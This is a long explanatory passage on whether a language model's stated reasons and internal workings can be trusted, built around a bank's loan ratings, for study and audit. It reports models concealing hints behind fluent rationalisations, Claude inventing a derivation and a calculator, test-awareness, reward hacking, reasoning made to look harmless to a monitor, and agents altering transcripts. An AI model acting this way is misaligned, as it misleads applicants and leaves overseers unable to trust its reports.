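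A model can therefore write a good justification for a rating regardless of what led to it. The bank could check this by telling the model that it had given the roofer a 4 and asking why. If the model now points to his eleven years in the trade and his unbroken rent payments, it can justify either rating. In a similar test, reported in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) showed models their own reasoning followed by a wrong answer and asked whether they agreed. A DeepSeek-R1 model agreed in 21.6% of cases.

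A chain of thought can also differ from the computation behind the rating, even though the model writes it before giving the rating. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model carries out many calculations in parallel but writes a single sequence of steps, so the text can omit a calculation that mattered. They describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when the right answer is 13, and a few lines later uses 13 without correcting the mistake. The 13 doesn't follow from the written steps, so it must have come from a calculation the model didn't write down.

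### Planting a hint

One way to test stated reasons is to add a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the model mentions it when it does. The bank could do this with 200 old loan files:

1. It has the model rate every file and saves the ratings and the chains of thought.
2. It adds a line to each file, such as "A colleague expects a rating of 4", always naming a rating the model didn't give. Then it has the model rate the files again.
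3. It counts the files in which the model switched to the rating in the added line. Suppose there are 40.
4. It reads the reasons for those 40 ratings and counts how many say that the line played a part. Suppose 10 do.

The disclosure rate is the share of changed ratings that came with a disclosure, which is 10 / 40 = 25%. In the remaining 30 of those 40 files, the line changed the rating but nobody could have learned this from the reasons. The other 160 files don't count, because the line didn't change their ratings.

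Some of the 40 ratings may have changed by chance, since the model can rate the same file differently on different runs. To allow for this, the bank could rate the original files a second time. If 8 of them change to the named rating without the added line, chance probably accounts for about 8 of the 40 changes. The disclosure rate for the rest would be about 10 / 32, or 31%.

A low disclosure rate is a clear warning, but a high one is less reassuring. Barez and colleagues note that the model may still leave out other factors, and that the steps it writes may have no effect on the answer.

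### From 25% to 90%

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave models example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez and colleagues report that the models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations and wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

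In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in the chain of thought about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice exam questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's size predicted its rate poorly. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young suggests that the figures differ because his hints were more explicit, his definition of disclosure was broader and the developer may have updated the model in the meantime. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

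The measured rate of disclosure also depends on how the texts are judged. Young judged the same 10,276 cases in two ways. In the first, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor said", and three language models voted on the texts without a match. By this method, 82.6% of the texts disclosed the hint. In the second, a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each text presented the answer as depending on the hint, and the rate was 69.7%. The gap was widest for hints that attributed an answer to a professor, where the first method gave 97.3% and the second 53.9%.

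The stricter reading suits the bank better. A text might read "A colleague expects a 4, but I will judge the facts myself" and then give a 4. A phrase search would count that as disclosure, even though the colleague's expectation influenced the score and the text denies it. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), recommends publishing the judging method with every disclosure rate, including the full instructions to any model used as a judge.

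Disclosure also depended on the kind of hint. By the stricter method, the models disclosed 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. This is a problem for banks, because loan files often contain earlier ratings and officers' notes, which are closer to the second kind of hint than the first.

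Young also compared the chain of thought with the final reply that a user would normally see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. The bank loses most of these mentions if it saves only the final reply, or if its supplier doesn't pass on the chain of thought.

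### Ordinary details in loan files

Planted hints are artificial, and researchers can plant only factors they have already thought of. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) therefore used a language model to read 30 files and suggest details that might matter. Software then wrote two versions of each file that differed only in one such detail, and the researchers compared the resulting decisions. They flagged a detail if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and appeared in the stated reasons in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

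Researchers tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Adding one sentence about an applicant's religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than members of the majority religion. When changing the religion changed the decision, the model cited religion in its reasons only 12.4% of the time. For two applications with identical finances, it described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have found it sensible.

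Two versions of Google's Gemma model approved formally worded applications more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, without citing tone as a reason. The roofer's test pointed to the same kind of fault, so the bank has good reason to take the test seriously.

Arcuschin and colleagues caution that an unmentioned factor can be legitimate, and that rewriting a file may change more than the intended detail. A flagged detail therefore needs further investigation before anyone calls it discrimination. But the method doesn't need access to a model's weights, so the bank could run it on its own files.

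### Removing or altering a step

The planted-hint test checks whether the model left something out of its reasons, but not whether its rating depends on the reasons it gave. Lanham and colleagues developed tests for this in 2023, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises three of them. The researchers asked for the answer without any reasoning, inserted mistakes into the reasoning, or rephrased it without changing its meaning. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in one step, it probably didn't depend on that step.

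Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, explain why these tests and planted hints can give different results. They require three things of a faithful chain of thought:

- It is sufficient, meaning that someone could predict the answer from it.
- It is complete, meaning that the original question or file contains nothing else that would help predict the answer.
- It is necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer.

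A text can have any of these properties without the others. Planting a hint can show that a model's stated reasons are incomplete, while removing a step tests whether that step is necessary. When Jia and colleagues compared two models, one disclosed 89.4% of hints and the other 54.3%. But the models ranked in the opposite order on one measure of necessity, which was based on how much their answers shifted when they couldn't use their reasoning. Sun found that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness doesn't consistently improve the others. If a supplier advertises a "faithfulness score", the bank should ask which test produced it.

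Basu and Chakraborty removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models on up to six tasks. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, removing a sentence changed the answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of the tasks. On medical exam questions the figure was 24.4%, although the model answered them all correctly. They suggest that its medical reasoning was shorter and had fewer separate steps.

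Most of the general-purpose models scored far lower. When GPT-5.4 judged whether reviews were positive or negative, removing a sentence from its reasoning changed its answer 0.1% of the time. Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 96% of maths word problems with step-by-step reasoning and 2% without it, yet removing any one step rarely changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern "scaffolding" and reasoning like GPT-5.4's "decoration".

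That label is too strong. GPT-5.4 gave five reasons for calling the words "very, very slow" negative, and each was enough to reach the verdict, so removing one couldn't change it. The models also saw the original question again with the remaining steps, so they could work out the answer from scratch. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a score of 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, which is implausible. But two routes would be enough, because if a step is missing from one, the other still leads to the answer. A low score shows that no single sentence was indispensable, but the model may still have used the text.

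Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used a test that makes it harder for a model to start again. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. They tried this only on questions the model had previously answered correctly. The results for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, were:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Wrong answer after the altered step |
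|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the task was for the model, the more its answer depended on the text. Among the exam subjects, the figure ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. The kind of alteration made little difference when Jia and Mu compared similar cases. They tested only three small models. The second showed the same pattern, but the third, which learned from a reasoning model, followed altered steps less often and showed a weaker pattern.

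These percentages understate how much the models use the text, because a model that corrects the mistake has also used the text. They also don't show that the text is complete. But if the pattern holds for the bank's model, an officer will learn least from its reasons in easy cases, such as an application from a civil servant with a permanent contract. In borderline cases the rating will depend more on the text, so a mistake in the text is more likely to carry over into the rating.

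### One result doesn't cover every use

A bank that uses one model for loans, CVs and customer questions can't test the model's reasons on one task and assume they are equally faithful on the others. The drop from at least 74% to 24% for o4-mini shows why. A general rule about medicine wouldn't correct for such drops, because Grok-4's reasoning mode showed the opposite pattern. Removing a reasoning step changed its answer 1.4% of the time on reviews and 48% of the time on medical questions.

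The factors that models leave out also vary. Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of gender and ethnicity that models didn't mention in all three tasks, but effects of writing style and language skills didn't appear consistently across tasks. So a bank that finds no effect of formal writing on its CV ranking still has to test its income ratings for one.

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports that models' answers depend more on their chain of thought in languages with less training data, especially on knowledge questions. A test in English is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave at a branch whose customers write in Estonian.

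The bank also cannot assume that an accurate model gives faithful reasons. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) found only weak or inconsistent links between the faithfulness of a chain of thought and the correctness of the answer. The bank has to test each use separately. Basu and Chakraborty put the computing cost of their test at $1 to $2 per model and task, so that cost is little reason not to test, though someone also has to prepare the files and read the results.

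### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain an output unless someone has verified it. By their criteria, the conclusion must depend on the stated steps, and the text must include every factor critical to the result. They also look for sound reasoning, though they accept that a faithful chain of thought may report bad reasoning. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, and 217 relied on the text as an account of the model's computation. In medicine, where they checked the classification by hand, 14 of 35 papers did so.

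Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an incomplete account isn't necessarily false. In their main experiments, the planted-hint test classed at least 80% of texts as unfaithful, but for some models more than half of those texts passed another test of faithfulness. When they had models answer the same question many times, the chance that at least one of 16 texts would mention a hint attributed to a professor rose to almost 90% for one model. But when hints were hidden in formatting or metadata, more attempts made little difference for the smaller models.

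In their most interesting experiment, they took a chain of thought that a model had written after seeing a hint, checked that it didn't mention the hint, and placed it after the same question without the hint. The model became more likely to give the hinted answer, so the chain of thought was influencing the answer and wasn't just a justification added afterwards.

This is a good argument against calling such texts meaningless, but it does little to help a refused applicant. If a colleague's note leads the model to write three paragraphs about slow winters, and those paragraphs then lower the rating, the roofer still doesn't learn about the note. He also gets only one letter, not 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the model they used to detect mentions of a hint missed about two thirds of them. They repeated two of the comparisons using only texts that contained none of the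 hint's words, and their findings held.

The case for the chain of thought is stronger for tasks that a model can't do without it. Barez and colleagues partly accept this view. A model that needs intermediate results to finish a long calculation has to write them down, so the text is part of the computation. Monitoring an agent's chain of thought can help even if the text is incomplete, because the agent may be unable to carry out a complicated plan to break the rules without writing some of it down.

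This argument is more convincing for an agent that checks a contract in 20 steps than for a rating from 1 to 5. The bank can test whether it applies by having the model rate 200 files without a chain of thought. If nearly all the ratings stay the same, the model didn't need the chain of thought. If accuracy drops sharply, the chain of thought matters, but it may still leave out a decisive detail.

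The text's value also depends on how the supplier trained the model. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. The bank should therefore ask its supplier whether training rewarded or penalized the model for how its chains of thought looked.

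The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues value a chain of thought that has been verified, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful. The papers differ mainly on what to assume about a chain of thought that nobody has checked. When a model explains a loan refusal, it is safer to assume that its reasons may be wrong, because the applicant would act on them.

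### When the bank can use the model's reasons

The answer depends on what the bank wants to use them for:

| Use | Can the bank rely on the stated reasons? |
|---|---|
| Giving an officer points to check | Yes, if she checks them against the file |
| Looking for faults in the model | Yes, as leads, but silence about a factor proves nothing |
| Telling an applicant why he got his rating | Only after tests confirm the reason for his file |
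| Showing that the model ignored gender or religion | No; the bank has to compare files that differ only in that detail |

An officer can use an unfaithful explanation because she is judging the application, not the model. If she reads in it that the roofer has no winter contracts, she can ask him for them, whether or not that point influenced the model. She should write down her own view before reading the model's reasons, since a fluent explanation may persuade her.

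The bank can't make the model's reasons faithful by demanding more justification. Basu and Chakraborty told one model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote more about the importance of its steps, but its answers depended on them only slightly more. Removing a step changed the answer 15.4% of the time, compared with 14.1% under the ordinary instruction.

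Nor is there an agreed disclosure rate above which reasons become reliable. At 25%, the bank clearly shouldn't send them to applicants as the explanation. At 90%, the model still fails to mention one influential hint in ten, and nobody can tell from a letter whether it is one of those cases. The rate is more useful as a warning to staff, next to the reasons on their screen:

> The AI model generated this text before it gave the rating. We have not confirmed that these reasons determined the rating. In our latest test on loan files, the model's reasons mentioned an added detail in only 10 of the 40 cases in which that detail changed the rating.

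If the bank asked for the reasons afterwards, it should state on the label that the text played no part in the rating. The bank should also record the test's date, the model version and how disclosure was judged.

The letter to the roofer needs different wording. If the bank's only evidence is the model's own text, it doesn't know whether "We rated your income 2 because you have little work in winter" is true. It does know its test results, so it could write: "When we added a signed contract for winter repairs to your description, the model rated your income 3 or more in 83 of 100 runs, compared with 22 without it. It also gave higher ratings when we put the same facts in more formal language, which should not matter, so an employee will reassess your income."

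## Examining a model's internal workings

The bank found that formal wording raised the roofer's rating, but its test didn't show what happened inside the model as it turned his description into a rating of 2. To see that, someone would have to look at the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a text, often thousands for each token.

Anyone who runs the model can save its activations, or change some of them partway through and let the calculation continue. If a pattern of activations seems to represent formal writing, they can remove it and see whether the rating changes. The bank does not have this access, so suppose its supplier agrees to help.

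### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that scores a model's activations for one concept. To build one for formal writing, the supplier could run 500 formal and 500 informal descriptions through the model and save the activations from one layer. Software then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. If there were only three activations, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and the probe's weights were 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8, the score would be the weighted sum, 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 = 1.5. With a threshold of 1, the probe would class the text as formal.

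In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on activations from just before a model starts writing its reasoning. They conclude that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before writing any reasoning. This makes it harder for a bank to present a chain of thought as the way the model reached a rating.

A probe shows that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. The roofer's text may hint that he is a man, and a probe may detect this even if his gender has no effect on the rating. Researchers therefore test for use with steering, which means adding a concept's pattern to the activations or subtracting it. If subtracting the pattern for formal writing lowers the ratings of formal descriptions, the model was probably using that pattern.

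In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misbehaviour in the tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations for a prompt that mentioned a test with those for a prompt that mentioned a real user. They subtracted the difference while the model ran, which seemed to stop it from treating the tests as tests, so they could measure its behaviour again.

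Probes need so little compute that they can run all the time. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is cheating on a task to earn a better score. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in good results.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a concept that somebody has thought to look for. Examining single neurons does not reliably reveal the others, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many neurons.

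A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It takes in the activations for one token and returns a short list of "features", each with a strength. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it strongly. During training, software adjusts the features to make this sum as small as possible:

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

- x is the list of activations.
- dᵢ is the pattern of activations that belongs to feature i, and fᵢ is the feature's strength, which can't be negative.
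- The first term measures how badly the features reconstruct x.
- The second term penalises the use of many features, and λ sets how heavily.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and there are three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two reconstruct x exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. The third reconstructs x alone with a strength of 5, so training favors it. Favoring short lists of features makes the result readable, but it assumes that the model really does use few concepts at a time.

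Anthropic applied the method to a single-layer language model in 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. To test a feature, researchers change its strength or copy it into another run. Chen, Plaat and van Stein took features from runs in which a model reasoned step by step through maths problems and put them into runs without reasoning. This made the right answers significantly more likely in a model with 2.8 billion weights but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million.

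Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders worked well for suggesting explanations nobody had expected, but probes and steering worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they were interested in. The supplier could therefore use an autoencoder to look for unexpected influences on the ratings, then build a probe for any it found.

Some researchers think this approach starts from a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable without a second model to untangle them. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image model made sense, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial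 AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire. If Cammarata is right about language models too, explaining them will be much easier than most of the field has assumed.

Inspectors can also find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) describes a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some tests that intervene on a model can also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An inspector could ask the supplier to run its tool on such a network too. If the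 tool finds a convincing "unsteady income" feature there, the one it found in the real model is weak evidence of how that model works.

### Attribution graphs

A list of features still doesn't show how the model got from a description to a rating. An attribution graph takes in one prompt and the output the model gave, and returns a diagram of the features involved and how strongly each influenced the next. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in four steps:

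1. They trained a replacement model that imitates the original's neurons using 30 million features.
2. They ran the prompt and added "error nodes" for everything the replacement got wrong. Nobody can interpret these nodes.
3. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, then removed the weak connections.
4. They grouped related features by hand and labelled the groups.

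For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The graph describes the replacement model, so its connections are only hypotheses about Claude. To test them, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated those for "California". The model answered "Sacramento". They consider changes in the final output the most important check, because some intermediate connections in a graph may not exist in the original.

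### Working backwards from a hint

The researchers used the same method to check a written derivation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, though the model can't calculate that cosine directly. They also told the model that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4.

Claude wrote what looked like a normal solution. It gave the cosine as about 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. The actual cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755, so the product is about 3.8. A reader who checked the steps only roughly might have accepted them.

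In the attribution graph, the calculation ran backward from the user's answer, 4. Features for the 4 combined with features for the coming multiplication by 5 to activate a feature for 4 / 5 = 0.8, which led the model to write 0.8 as the cosine. Multiplying 0.8 by 5 was therefore bound to give the user's answer.

The researchers tested this in two ways. First, they suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the answer away from 0.8, as the graph predicted. Second, they changed the answer the user claimed to have found, and Claude's derivation consistently ended at the new number. If the user suggested 3, for example, Claude would need a cosine of 0.6 to reach it.

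Two comparisons strengthen the case. When the problem needed the square root of 0.64, which Claude can work out, the graph showed Claude using the square root of 64. Claude found 8 every time, whatever answer the user suggested. When it had to find the cosine with no hint, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers couldn't rule out that their tool had missed one.

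The graph doesn't show why Claude relied on the hint. The method copies the original model's attention without explaining it, so the graph can't show any cause that lies there. The researchers also had a clear idea of what they would find, which an auditor reviewing a loan file usually won't have.

If a loan file contains a note from a colleague who expects a rating of 4, a graph might show whether the note determined the model's rating for that file, which can't be learned from how often the model discloses planted hints.

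### How much a graph captures

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of a model's computation these graphs capture. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the ones that worked. They say that even for these successful prompts, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The work also took a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). At three hours each, 1,000 loan applications would take one person nearly two years, and at the same success rate about 750 of the graphs would explain little. AI assistance may have reduced the time since then, but the bank's instructions and an applicant's description are longer than most of the prompts in the study.

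### Turning activations into text

Newer tools describe activations in words rather than in a diagram. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that uses two copies of a language model. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for a close reconstruction, so the description has to contain much of the activation's information.

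For the roofer, the text might mention seasonal work, a tradesman and an informal style. Such descriptions can reveal details a model has inferred about a person, including gender and occupation. That could alert the bank to a possible source of discrimination. As with a probe, however, the model may not have used the detail.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A description could include an invented detail and still allow a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. The supplier could also delete "informal style" from the roofer's description, have the second copy turn the edited text back into an activation, put that into the original model and see whether the rating rises.

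Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model had registered that it was in a test but didn't write this down. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

A related tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts a model represents at each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that better identifies the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result like preliminary work presented at a lab meeting.

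### The case for looking inside

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was a prominent advocate of this research in 2025. The best argument for it is that other kinds of evidence do not show the process that produced an output. A written explanation may be invented, as in the cosine example. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs tried, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a language model carries out that procedure in its activations.

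In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about safety. They doubt that anyone can credibly rule out deceptive abilities or hidden backdoors in a model without understanding how it makes decisions. Tests can show that a model fails, but understanding the mechanism can show why and suggest a fix.

The argument has become more urgent as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

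The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows the limits of working without such tools. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to alter those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the ones it evaluated. But OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. If so, chain-of-thought monitoring, which takes fewer resources than examining a model's internal workings, would have been enough to stop the attack, though perhaps not to explain it afterwards.

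### Two laboratories change course

Even people who accept this argument have become less confident that anyone will fully explain a large model soon. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Nanda pointed out that the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not relied on near-complete understanding, because subtracting one pattern was enough. He said that reverse-engineering a model completely enough to be sure it contained no deception was a narrow aim.

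Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks but now favours work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

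Both teams still study models' internal workings. Lindsey says investigations of real incidents increasingly need this research because they often depend on knowing what led a model to act. Both teams now ask whether a partial finding helps with a specific task. That is also the right question for the bank, which doesn't need a full account of the model to find out whether writing style affects the ratings.

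Interpretability methods have had mixed practical results so far. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which ordinary prompting and further training often steered models better than these methods did. They also criticize much of the research for using small models and simplified tasks, often predicting a single token, so its findings may not carry over to real use.

### What a bank or an authority can use today

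Most of these methods need a model's weights and activations, as Orgad and colleagues note, so customers of closed models can't use them, but a bank that runs an open model could. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for popular open models, and the improved Jacobian lens comes with code and a demonstration on an open model. The bank would still need staff who understand the tools, and the results would apply only to the model it examined.

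If the model is closed, the bank depends on its supplier, or someone the supplier gives access to, to examine it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This could allow much better checks, but the plan is voluntary. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model under the AI Act, but it would also need people who can use the tools. To produce attribution graphs, it would need a replacement model trained to imitate the one under examination, and the provider is best placed to supply that replacement.

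Even access to the company may not be enough to examine a model's internals. Henry quotes METR as saying that it couldn't query the main model in the Hugging Face case, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Authorities that want to do so after an incident would have to make sure the company keeps both the model and the logs available.

Once trained, a probe adds little to the cost of running a model, so a supplier could check every loan application for a known fault. A graph costs more and makes sense only for a few disputed cases or for a fault that affects many people. In a 2026 comparison, tools that give a more detailed view of a model did not help people predict what it would do, so an authority should not assume that they will.

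A finding from one task may not hold for another. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, and they can't guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found a contrast between two models, which is a reason not to assume that results from a smaller model apply to a larger one.

No current tool can show that a dangerous mechanism is absent. Suppose the supplier runs the model on 10,000 loan files, looks for a feature that represents ethnicity and affects the rating, and finds none. Ethnicity could still affect the rating through the error nodes or the attention, or only in files with different wording. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many techniques for monitoring AI as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

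An authority could accept a statement such as "We subtracted the pattern for formal writing in 200 files, and 30 ratings changed" if the supplier also reported how many ratings changed when it subtracted a random pattern of the same size. It shouldn't accept the broader claim "The model contains no mechanism for discriminating".

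## Testing whether an explanation helps its reader

Suppose the bank tells its loan officers that the language model rates an income by how regular it sounds in the applicant's description. Even if this is true, an officer who reads it may not know which applicants the model will underrate. The bank can test whether she has learned anything from the explanation by asking her to predict what the model will do.

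### The prediction test

Researchers call this test counterfactual simulatability. It has five steps:

1. Give a reader an application, the model's rating and the explanation.
2. Change one detail of the application.
3. Ask the reader what rating the model will give now.
4. Run the model on the changed application and mark the answer.
5. Do the same with other readers who get no explanation.

The comparison group is necessary because people can guess many of the answers without an explanation. Most officers would expect a signed contract for winter repairs to raise the roofer's rating. Few would guess that more formal wording also raises it, so officers who can predict this because of the explanation have learned something from it. The test also needs changes that don't affect the rating, or a reader could get full marks by always predicting a change.

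Suppose each group makes 400 predictions. Readers without the explanation get 60% right and readers with it get 62%. The margin of error for the difference, at the usual 95% level, is:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 400 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 400) ≈ 0.07

The true difference could therefore plausibly lie between 5 points worse and 9 points better, so the bank hasn't shown that the explanation helps or that it is useless. To get the margin down to 2 points, the bank would need about 4,600 predictions in each group. The formula treats every prediction as independent. If 20 officers make 20 predictions each, the real margin is probably wider, because some officers are better at predicting than others.

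### Mistakes from ordinary use

Earlier tests of this kind mostly relied on hints that researchers had planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. They built a system called CHIVE, which works in four steps:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
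2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate AI judge checks whether these experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function with two inputs called "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. The names seem to have caused most of these errors, because the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses when the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

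The researchers turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs". They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had moved it by at most 15. Another AI model then read the original conversation and estimated how likely each claim was to be true, once from the conversation alone and once with each of three tools for interpreting the first model's activations. The tools were the sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders described earlier, and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

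The scores below cover 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
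| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same for a second, smaller model, and for Gemma when the predictor could use the tools more often.

The main reason seems to be that the tools' output named the relevant concepts but almost never included how one caused another. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 claims in which the edit had changed the behaviour, and the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for three of them. Weaker hints were common, but the predictor could mostly get the same information from the conversation.

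Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. When a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor incorrectly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

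The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a model to hide a secret or an odd habit. Such a secret can show up in the activations as an unexpected concept, while an ordinary mistake usually comes from a detail of the prompt that anyone can read.

The study's readers were AI models, and people might use the tools differently. The result also doesn't cover steering, because the predictors could read activations but not change them. Letting them make changes would have come close to letting them run the experiment. The researchers also point out that anyone who can query the model can make the edit and see what happens, as the bank did with the roofer's description. An investigation by CHIVE cost only one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

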